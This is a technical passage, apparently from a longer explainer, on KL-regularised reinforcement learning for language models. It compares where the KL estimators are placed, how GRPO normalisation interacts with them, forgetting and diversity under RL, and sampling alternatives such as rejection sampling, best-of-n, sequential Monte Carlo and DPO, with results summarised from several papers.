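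This is the gradient of the divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. The table shows all four cases for the policy that says "yes" 90% of the time, whose only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of "yes". A positive gradient means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.20 (correct) | 0 |
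| K3 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. The policy already produces "no" rarely, and K3 gives each remaining "no" a large penalty of 2.39, so RL makes "no" rarer still. K1 gives the same answer a bonus.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the loss versions in the pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source training libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct. They call the regularising effect of K3 in the loss incidental. Multiplying the added term $u - 1$ by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the strength of the penalty by the same constant. They also point out that half the squared log ratio, known as K2, has exactly the right gradient in the loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence (0.29 instead of 0.37 in the example).

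If an output is a single choice, using K3 in the loss leads to the optimum $\beta\,\pi_0(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$ derived earlier for the reversed penalty. Tang and Munos checked this on problems with 100 possible outputs. The policy ended closer to the posterior as they increased the number of samples per update with the correct gradient, but it settled near the reversed-penalty optimum when they used K3 in the loss.

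### Penalties that fall on later tokens

Most code computes the penalty separately for each token of an output. Even the correct gradient for each token's own penalty leaves out part of the gradient of the total penalty, because an early token also affects the penalties on later tokens.

Suppose the first token is A or B, with equal probability under the reference model, and $\beta = 0.1$. Every continuation after A has reward 0.8. After B, one continuation has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and the reference model writes the rewarded one 0.7% of the time. A is about 19 times as likely as B under the posterior, because a policy that chooses B then incurs a penalty of almost 0.5 for writing the rewarded continuation. If the update for each token includes only that token's own penalty, the policy still learns to write the rewarded continuation after B, but the penalty for doing so doesn't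 affect the choice of first token. Training then makes B about 7 times as likely as A.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse a penalty of this local kind for a small transformer that writes paths through a graph. At a stable point, they prove, each next step has a probability of either zero or

$$\pi(v) \propto \pi_0(v)\, e^{p(v)/\beta}$$

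where $p(v)$ is the chance that the policy completes a valid path after that step. This resembles the posterior for the next token, but it has the policy's expected reward where the posterior has the soft value, which also accounts for later penalties.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the missing part in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. For the usual divergence, the weight on each token should include the log ratios of all later tokens as well as its own. Putting K1 in the reward includes them automatically, but GRPO normalises rewards by subtracting the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If K1 is added before this step and every answer in a group passes, the rewards differ only by $\beta$ times K1, and the division cancels $\beta$, so the update is the same at $\beta = 0.001$ as at $\beta = 0.1$.

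Yao and colleagues therefore normalise only the checker's reward, then add the penalty for present and future tokens. In their main experiment with a large model, this method improved pass@16 on mathematics and kept the policy more varied and closer to the reference model than a penalty in the loss did.

The normalisation also changes the target. For a 0/1 reward and very large groups, GRPO increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{\mu}$ for each prompt, where $\mu$ is the pass rate. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 99%, and unlimited as $\mu$ approaches 1. With a correct KL penalty, the best policy still keeps the reference model's proportions among passing answers, but its pass rate would have to satisfy

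$$\log \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} - \log \frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0} = \frac{1}{\beta \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

This equation has no solution for small $\beta$, because the right-hand side is always larger. The objective then increases up to a pass rate of 100%, where the best policy is the filtered model. This happens at any $\beta$ below about 0.28 for a question that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts. So $1/\beta$ is no longer the log Bayes factor for passing. Finite group sizes limit the effect in practice. With groups of 16, most groups contain no failures once the pass rate exceeds about 96%, and a group without failures gives no reward signal to oppose the penalty.

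### Samples from an older policy

Efficient training systems often make several updates with each large batch of outputs, so the samples come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's penalty then lacks the importance weight $w = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which corrects for sampling from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of $\pi_\theta$.

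The weight matters even when the two policies are equal. Differentiating $w \cdot \mathrm{K3}$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta (w \cdot \mathrm{K3}) = w\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{K3} + w\, \mathrm{K3}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

At $w = 1$ these are the two terms of the product rule. In the yes/no example they are 0.40 and −0.20, and they sum to the correct 0.20. At least for a single choice, then, the importance weight corrects for the reversed direction as well as the outdated samples. For a whole text, the weight is the product of one ratio per token, and Shah and colleagues warn that it varies too much to be practical for long outputs.

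### What the errors do to language models

Shah and colleagues compared the four placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled from the current policy and used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

| Placement | Average gradient | Result |
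|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong, and can point away from the reference model | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | Reversed KL for each token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of the values in between. The stable Qwen runs did about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected if the penalty averages to zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse with K3 in the reward. A more specific possible explanation is the sign error in the yes/no example, which makes rare outputs ever rarer.

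Both stable placements did better at smaller $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on average. The tests outside mathematics covered college-level physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These percentages are relative to the lower score, so a 6.2% difference from a score of 50 would be about 3 points. Shah and colleagues conclude that an unbiased gradient should be the default. In a further test at $\beta = 0.1$, they put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. This also beat K3 in the loss alone.

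However, the same $\beta$ doesn't restrain the model equally in the two methods, which weakens the comparison. In the yes/no example, K3 in the loss pulls the model back twice as strongly as the correct penalty. In Shah and colleagues' runs, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ stayed lower with K3 in the loss. Since smaller values of $\beta$ gave better scores, some of the advantage of K1 in the reward may come from a weaker penalty. A fairer test would compare the trained models at equal divergence from the reference model.

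Tang and Munos plotted reward against divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same problems. At $\beta = 0.001$, the correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave similar curves. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of the divergence were nearly equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model purely to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence between the two. K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence. The correct gradient for each token reduced it, and including the effect on later tokens reduced it faster. The choice of gradient therefore probably matters little in short runs that keep the policy close to the reference model, and more in long runs.

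Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, where the copy of the model that writes the answers lags several updates behind the one being trained. All four placements have biased gradients in this setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at $\beta = 0.005$ and three levels of lag. Training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable without a penalty. The results were the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. A penalty can evidently stabilise training even when it doesn't lead to the exact posterior.

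### Training without a penalty

Computing the penalty requires running the reference model on every sampled output, which takes memory and time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO published in 2025, omits the penalty. Shah and colleagues say the reasons given were that the policy can explore more freely and training needs less memory. They also say that Prime-RL, one of the libraries they used, seems to have removed the KL term from its loss. In their test on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, with samples from the current policy, training without a penalty gave the best score.

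Without a penalty, training no longer has a posterior as its target. With a 0/1 reward, the filtered model and a policy that always writes the same memorised correct answer get the same expected reward. Which one a run approaches depends on the algorithm and on when training stops.

In one idealised case, stopping early is the same as choosing $\beta$. Since natural-gradient ascent without a penalty increases log ratios at the rate $r_i - r_j$, the policy after training for a time $t$ is

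$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}$$

which is the exact posterior at $\beta = 1/t$. A run of this kind passes through the posterior for every $\beta$ in turn, from the reference model onwards. Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't follow this path, but a short run still tends to end near its starting point.

Clipping, which PPO, GRPO and DAPO all use, restrains how far the policy moves in each round of updates but, unlike the KL penalty, not how far it moves in total. It stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the ratio to the policy that generated the sample exceeds a limit such as 1.2. Raising a token's probability by a factor of 1.2 in each of 100 rounds would multiply it by about 80 million.

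The policy is also restrained by learning only from its own outputs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this makes RL settle on solutions close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers has no such tendency, since the model may be very unlikely to write those answers itself.

### Forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with GRPO, a 0/1 reward and no penalty. They also fine-tuned the same model on example answers to the same prompts. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the models on unrelated skills, including general knowledge, following instructions and programming. As accuracy on the new task increased, the RL models kept almost all of their earlier skills, while the fine-tuned models lost a substantial part of theirs. The difference was largest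 when the new task was mathematics.

The KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting regardless of the training method. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. A small image classifier was also tested. It first learned to classify digits and clothes, and then only to tell whether a digit is even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the task had many correct solutions, as most writing tasks do. For this classifier, the curve explained 96% of the variation.

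The most informative test used the same classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which perfectly accurate labelling was closest in KL to the original model, and used it for supervised training. With the divergence in the usual direction, this labelling is the filtered model. Training directly towards it caused less forgetting than penalty-free RL, which only came close to the filtered model. In another test, a supervised model trained on the outputs of an RL model matched that model's balance of accuracy and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends mainly on the distribution the model ends up with, and less on the algorithm.

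A competing explanation is that RL forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that differed in whether they used wrong answers and whether they sampled from the current policy. The methods that sampled from the current policy moved less in KL, with or without wrong answers.

The evidence is good for models of this size and fairly narrow tasks. It doesn't establish that RL without a penalty is safe for much longer runs, because the same law predicts more forgetting as the divergence grows. In a theoretical analysis of TTT-Discover, a recent method whose objective favours the highest rewards, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that an old behaviour can disappear when it competes with a new one for probability and the KL penalty is too weak.

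They also point out that even a good target can fail in small batches. If the old behaviour has a probability of 2%, about 27% of 64-sample batches contain no example of it, and the update is then based only on the new behaviour. Replaying old samples with suitable weights avoids this without changing the objective.

### Diversity

Staying close to the reference model in KL doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare one 1% of the time. The filtered model keeps both methods and is 2.30 nats from the reference model. A policy that always uses the common method is only slightly further away, at 2.41 nats. A policy that always imitates one particular solution with a reference probability of $e^{-50}$ would be 50 nats away. A model trained by RL without a penalty can therefore forget much less than one trained by supervised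 fine-tuning and still lose nearly all of its alternative solutions.

Wang and colleagues observed this loss directly. They generated a graph with 100 nodes, trained a one-layer transformer on example paths between some pairs of nodes, then applied RL with a reward for valid paths. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs improved, then declined as the variety disappeared. With a penalty, the model kept producing many different paths, but its training accuracy stayed below 100%. A larger penalty coefficient increased variety but lowered accuracy.

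They also prove that, on average, the policy keeps moving away from an even spread over correct steps after it has stopped making mistakes. The proof assumes that a correct path earns a reward of 1 and that the algorithm subtracts nothing from it. Each sampled path then becomes more likely just because it was sampled. GRPO and RLOO subtract an average reward, so a group of answers that all pass produces no reward signal and this drift stops. With either kind of algorithm, the policy can lose diversity while some answers still fail.

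If the starting model is weak, the penalty may do more harm than good. Wang and colleagues point out that the penalty keeps a valid step from becoming very likely if the starting model almost never took it, and suggest that this explains why published results on the penalty disagree. The exact posterior also keeps such a step from becoming very likely.

### Resetting the reference model

A compromise is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. Suppose each round of training reaches its exact optimum. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. With $\pi_1$ as the new reference model, the next gives

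$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{2r(y)/\beta}$$

and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)/\beta}$$

So $k$ exactly solved rounds at $\beta$ equal one round at $\beta/k$. If the coefficient changes between rounds, the values of $1/\beta$ add up.

In Bayesian terms, this is ordinary sequential updating if each round brings new evidence, such as judgements from a different group of people. If all $k$ rounds use the same reward, it counts the same evidence $k$ times.

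This procedure is called mirror descent in optimisation theory. It repeatedly improves a linear objective minus a divergence from the current point. The average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it needs no linear approximation, and $1/\beta$ is the step size. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the procedure approaches natural-gradient ascent. A fixed $\beta$ then affects how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up. Given enough rounds, the policy approaches the filtered model of the original $\pi_0$ if the reward is 0/1, and concentrates on the top-scoring outputs if the reward is graded.

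This makes the reported divergence easy to misread. For small steps, the divergence from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds. If each of ten rounds moves the model 0.01 nats from that round's reference model, the final model is about 1 nat from the original, not 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues use such resets, replacing the reference model with the current policy after a fixed number of updates or when the average divergence per token exceeds a limit. This lets the policy move well away from its starting point. The reference model is then the same policy that generated the samples, so the code can store its probabilities and needs only one model in memory during the update. Right after a reset, the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the penalty would have no effect if the reset came after every update.

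The table gives their accuracy after 400 steps for Qwen3-4B on two sets of 30 competition problems, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Moving reference, usual KL direction | 57.1% | 50.7% |
| Moving reference, reversed KL direction | 59.1% | 48.3% |

The versions with a moving reference model did best, but they also use different importance weights and clipping, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the resets. Another implementation with the usual direction of the divergence reached only 45.4% on AIME 2024, below DAPO. The details of the update seem to matter at least as much as the direction. Shah and colleagues also cite Bartoldson and colleagues for the finding that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

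In practice, a training round doesn't reach its exact optimum, and resetting the reference model builds the resulting errors into the prior. Suppose poor sampling lowers the probability of a rare correct answer from 1% to 0.01%. With the original reference model, the modified reward gives that answer a bonus of $\beta \ln 100 \approx 4.6\beta$, which encourages its recovery. After a reset, the bonus is zero because 0.01% is now the prior probability, and the penalty discourages raising it again.

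## Reaching the same posterior without reinforcement learning

The reward, the reference model and $\beta$ determine the posterior, and RL is only one way to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues borrow a distinction from probabilistic programming to divide fine-tuning into two steps: modelling, which chooses the target distribution, for instance by exponentiating a reward, and inference, which finds a way to sample from it. KL-regularised RL handles the inference step by variational inference. Sampling methods instead keep the reference model's weights fixed and change how developers draw text from it.

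This division separates failures of the target from failures of inference. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, the exact posterior favours them too, and better training won't help. But if a checker accepts many different proofs and the trained model writes only one of them, the posterior is varied and the inference is at fault. One way to tell which has happened is to sample from the posterior by a second method and see whether the problem remains. Developers could also use this method to inspect a target before training on it.

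In practice the two steps aren't fully independent, because a method such as MARA depends on training that stops well short of its exact target.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling. Draw an output $y$ from the reference model, accept it with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r(y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

and otherwise discard it and draw again. The chance of drawing and accepting $y$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the accepted outputs follow the posterior exactly. This procedure actually tosses the biased coin from the derivation of the evidence lower bound, and keeps an output only if the coin comes up "optimal". With a yes/no filter, it simply discards every output that fails.

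The average number of draws per accepted output is $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z$. For the three greetings, this is $7.389/2.154 \approx 3.4$ at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the sampler rejects almost everything except "Good evening", which the reference model generates with probability 0.1, so the average rises to about 10 draws.

This number is also the largest factor by which the posterior increases the probability of any output. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of "Good evening" rises from 0.10 to 0.34. The logarithm of this factor is at least $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)$, because the KL divergence is the average of the log ratio. Sampling from a posterior that is 10 nats from the reference model, the divergence Ziegler and colleagues chose for positive sentiment, therefore takes at least 22,000 draws per accepted output.

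Long outputs require many more draws because the factors for their parts multiply. If an output consisted of ten independent greetings and the reward were the sum of theirs, each accepted output would take $3.43^{10}$, or about 225,000, draws. Rejection sampling also evaluates a text only after generating all of it, so a mistake in the first sentence wastes the computation spent on the rest.

The method also requires $r_{\max}$. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that a maximum is easy to find when the factor multiplying $\pi_0$ is a yes/no check or a probability, since neither can exceed 1. A learned reward model usually has no known maximum. At $\beta = 0.1$, overestimating it by 1 multiplies the number of draws by about 22,000. Underestimating it treats all outputs with rewards above the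 estimate as equally good.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no $\beta$, $r_{\max}$ or training, and the number of samples is fixed in advance. But $n$ also limits how far the output distribution can move from the reference model. The returned output must be among the $n$ draws, so no output can be more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference model, and the KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $\log n$.

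Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers give as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula gives 3.6 at $n = 100$ and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when every output is so rare that the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is 0.02 nats for $n = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

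The best-of-$n$ distribution is itself a Bayesian posterior, whose prior is the reference model and whose evidence is the event that the output scored higher than $n-1$ other reference outputs, with ties broken at random. If individual outputs are rare, the likelihood is $u(y)^{n-1}$, where $u(y)$ is the fraction of reference outputs that score below $y$. So best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the rewards. If "Good evening" had a reward of 100 instead of 2, the best-of-$n$ distribution would not change, but the posterior for $r$ would change greatly.

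The two distributions can still be close. The table compares them for the greetings, with $\beta$ chosen so that both are 0.52 nats from the reference model.

| Method | "Hello" | "Good day" | "Good evening" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 |
| Posterior at $\beta = 0.755$ | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.26 |

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that any method with nearly the best possible reward for its divergence from the reference model must be close to the posterior. In the notation used here, if a policy is no further from the reference model than the posterior is, and its average reward is $\epsilon$ lower, then its reverse KL to the posterior is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. For best-of-4, this bound is $0.045/0.755 \approx 0.06$ nats. The guarantee is weak when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta =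 0.001$, a policy whose average reward is 0.01 lower could still be 10 nats from the posterior.

An exact match requires $e^{r/\beta}$ to be proportional to $u^{n-1}$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that when all rewards are distinct, this happens only if the gap between the maximum reward and the reward of a random reference output is exponentially distributed. The mean gap must then be $\beta(n-1)$.

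With a 0/1 checker, ties are common and best-of-$n$ always matches the posterior exactly for some $\beta$. It returns a passing output with probability $1 - (1-\mu_0)^n$ and, like the posterior, keeps the reference model's proportions among passing outputs. If the reference model passes 1% of the time, best-of-100 passes 63% of the time and equals the posterior at $\beta \approx 0.19$. A developer with a checker and enough compute to draw the samples can therefore sample from the exact posterior, without the changes RL can cause in the relative probabilities of correct answers.

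Theory gives only limited support for treating the two methods as equivalent on long texts. Yang and colleagues show that the methods become equivalent as the text grows, if each token is independent of the others and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local terms. But both results assume that the number of samples, $n$, grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 1,000 tokens needs $e^{100}$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show only that the divergence per token vanishes, so the divergence over whole texts could still be large.

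Best-of-$n$ does well in practice at small divergences. According to Beirami and colleagues' bounds, it can beat the reference model in up to $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons. For $n = 10$, that is 91%, at a divergence of at most 1.4 nats. They cite several studies in which it achieved a better trade-off between this win rate and divergence than KL-regularised RL. Part of the advantage may come from using win rate as the measure, because the posterior maximises average reward at a given divergence, not win rate. The rest suggests that the RL-trained models had not reached their posteriors.

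Best-of-$n$ sampling has to generate $n$ samples for every answer, whereas training is done only once. Developers can combine the two by fine-tuning a model on best-of-$n$ outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Both methods waste effort because they score only finished texts. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead selects among partial texts, using a lookahead function $\psi(h)$ that estimates how promising a partial text $h$ is. The ideal choice is $W(h)$, the average exponentiated reward over the reference model's completions of $h$.

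Suppose we run SMC on the greetings with ten texts at $\beta = 1$. The reference model writes the first word of each, typically "Hello" six times and "Good" four times. Each text's weight is its lookahead value $W$ after the new word divided by its value before it. The starting value is the same for all ten, so only $W$ after the first word matters, which is 1 for "Hello" and 3.886 for "Good". The algorithm then draws ten texts from these with replacement, in proportion to their weights. On average, 7.2 of the ten drawn begin with "Good", matching the posterior probability of 0.72.

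The texts that begin with "Good" then continue with "day" or "evening". These texts are now complete, so the exponentiated reward replaces the lookahead value in the numerator. "Good day" gets a weight of $2.718/3.886 \approx 0.70$, "Good evening" gets $7.389/3.886 \approx 1.90$, and "Hello" keeps a weight of 1. A final round of selection gives the posterior proportions of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, apart from random variation.

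The final weights use the true reward, so they correct for errors in the lookahead function. The result converges to the posterior as the number of texts grows even if that function is poor, but convergence may then take far more texts.

A good lookahead function can also be used to choose the tokens, not just to select among samples from the reference model. The sampler picks each next token $v$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(v \mid h)\,\psi(hv)$. If $\psi$ equals $W$, this is the next-token posterior, so a single text sampled this way is an exact sample from the posterior over texts.

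Zhao and colleagues train $\psi$ by a contrastive method that raises its value on partial texts from the posterior, or from an SMC approximation to it, and lowers its value on those that the current $\psi$ favours. In one test, they sampled from a small model trained on children's stories, targeting outputs that a classifier rated as toxic with more than 99% confidence. Finding such rare outputs is useful for training models to avoid them. Rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws for this task. SMC with the learned function came close to exact sampling, and it needed orders of magnitude fewer texts when the function was also used to choose the tokens.

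The same paper measures how far trained models are from their posteriors. The identity gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z - J(\pi)/\beta$, so only $\log Z$ is missing. SMC gives a lower bound on it. A modified run that includes one exact sample from the posterior and always keeps it gives an upper bound, and the two bounds converge as the number of texts grows.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to three tasks: toxic stories, one-star product reviews, and infilling, where the model writes the 15 tokens that come before a given ten-token ending. Exact posterior samples are easy to get for infilling, because the first 15 tokens of any 25-token text sampled from the reference model are an exact posterior sample given the last ten. The table shows the reverse and forward KL to the posterior, in nats.

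| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive lookahead, one text | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| DPG (trained on forward KL) | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO (trained on reverse KL) | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

On toxic stories, each method did relatively well on the divergence it was trained to minimise. On infilling, PPO ended further from the posterior than DPG even in reverse KL, the divergence PPO targets. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of inference, because both methods had the same target. DPG had the advantage of learning from exact samples, whereas PPO learned only from its own outputs. The models were small and the texts short, so the numbers don't transfer to current systems, but the results show that an RL-trained model can be many nats from its posterior.

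Approximating the posterior more closely also seems to help with practical tasks. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses SMC to make models satisfy constraints, and reports that better approximations were associated with better performance on several difficult benchmarks.

However, the lookahead function has to rank partial outputs for the same prompt accurately, because SMC only compares those. *LatticeSMC* (2026) tested a learned function on a generator with 4 million parameters. The function predicted future reward well overall, with a fit of 0.90, but using it lowered the reward by 0.05 compared with the same sampler without lookahead. On a 38-million-parameter generator, it lowered the reward by 0.02. Most of the function's apparent accuracy came from distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones, and its ranking of partial outputs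 for the same prompt was uninformative. The weights are exponentials, so its typical error of 4.3 nats also multiplied or divided them by about 70.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, work out how accurate the lookahead function must be. The ideal $W(h)$ equals the average of $W$ after one more step. Their Bellman error $\varepsilon$ is the largest relative amount by which a lookahead function violates this equality. For a text written in $T$ steps, they prove that in the worst case the number of operations any sampler needs grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$. This number grows exponentially with $T$ unless $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, in which case SMC needs only polynomial time.

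Their guarantee for SMC still requires many partial texts. Suppose a text has 100 steps, the lookahead value at most doubles or halves at each step, and we tolerate a total variation distance of 0.1 from the posterior. Then about 12 million partial texts suffice at a Bellman error of 1%, and about 58,000 at 0.1%. Fewer may be enough in practice.

For very accurate samples, Zhu and Lu suggest using the lookahead function to write one text at a time, deciding each time whether the new text should replace the current one. The decision rule, Metropolis–Hastings, compares how much each text's probability falls short of its posterior value. Reducing the tolerated error from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the bound on computing time by 100 for SMC, but only by about 9 for this method.

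### Direct preference optimisation

Sampling methods pay for every answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy instead, but without a separate reward model and without RL. It starts by solving the posterior formula for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Every reward function thus corresponds to a posterior, and the posterior determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that labellers prefer $a$ to $b$ as $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Both texts answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both and cancels when we insert the formula:

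$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_0(b)} \right)$$

This expresses human choices in terms of the posterior, with no reward and no normalising constant. DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair in which labellers preferred $a$ to $b$, the loss is

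$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{\pi_0(b)} \right)$$

In the greetings example, at $\beta = 1$, the posterior multiplies the probability of "Good evening" by 3.43 and that of "Hello" by 0.464. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2, which is also the difference in reward, so labellers should prefer "Good evening" 88% of the time. If they do, and their preferences within the other pairs also match the predicted rates, the posterior minimises the loss.

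Beirami and colleagues list DPO among the methods that try to solve the penalised objective. DPO reaches the same optimum as KL-regularised RL if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers' choices, the comparisons connect all the outputs that matter, and the network can represent the posterior.

The condition on comparisons is the main difference from on-policy training, which learns from the policy's own current outputs. The DPO loss depends only on the texts in the data. Suppose the data compare "Good day" with "Good evening" but never include "Hello". The loss then determines only the ratio of the first two texts' probabilities, so a policy that writes "Hello" 99.9% of the time can fit the data as well as the posterior does. On-policy RL would keep sampling "Hello" and receive its reward of 0. In DPO, only the network's generalisation from the recorded texts keeps probability from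 moving to texts that nobody has compared. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own outputs reduces the problem but brings back some of the work that DPO avoids.

If the network can't represent the posterior, the two methods also reach different policies. In the example of two-word greetings, the choice of second word can't depend on the first. At $\beta = 0.257$, the policy with the highest penalised reward writes "Guten Tag" 95% of the time. DPO with equal numbers of comparisons for every pair leaves the policy at the reference model, which writes each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. Making "Guten" more likely improves the fit to the preference for "Guten Tag" over "Buenos Tag", but worsens the fit to the preference for "Buenos días" over "Guten días" by the same amount.

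The recorded choices can also be too one-sided. If each pair has a single label, the data appear to show a 100% preference, which corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the rejected text becomes less likely, whatever the value of $\beta$. A reward model has the same problem in principle, but its scores stay finite after limited training, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves. DPO has no second stage, so only early stopping and the network's limits restrain it.

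### Sampling actions in games

The methods so far produce complete texts. For text-based games, Yan and colleagues built a sampler that instead chooses one action at a time, weighting a fixed language model's proposals by an estimate $Q$ of future reward.

Their games include ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with up to 50 legal actions at a time, and Overcooked, a cooking game with up to eight. A simple rule translates the language model's free-form suggestions into legal actions. Training updates only a small network on top of a frozen text encoder. Both exploration and the estimate of how good the next situation is are limited to the proposed actions. Yan and colleagues report that these priors reduced by more than 90% the number of samples needed to learn from a fixed log of past games. The method therefore needs less experience of the game, but every decision still requires several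 outputs from the language model.

They also tried the variational approach, fine-tuning a small language model with PPO and a KL penalty towards the large one. They point out that this can be difficult in practice, so they prefer direct sampling.

Like best-of-$n$, their method can't choose an action that the language model doesn't propose. An action with a prior probability of 1% appears in only 5% of sets of five proposals, so the method rarely chooses it, however high its estimated value is.

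### Whether reinforcement learning is the right framework

Korbak and colleagues suggest that RL may not be an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models, and that the label "RL" is "just a redescription" that happens to fit the modified reward $R$. Their evidence is what they call a double dissociation, in which text degenerates under RL without divergence minimisation but not under divergence minimisation without RL.

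KL-regularised RL alone can't settle this, because it does both at once. Only methods that do one without the other can provide evidence.

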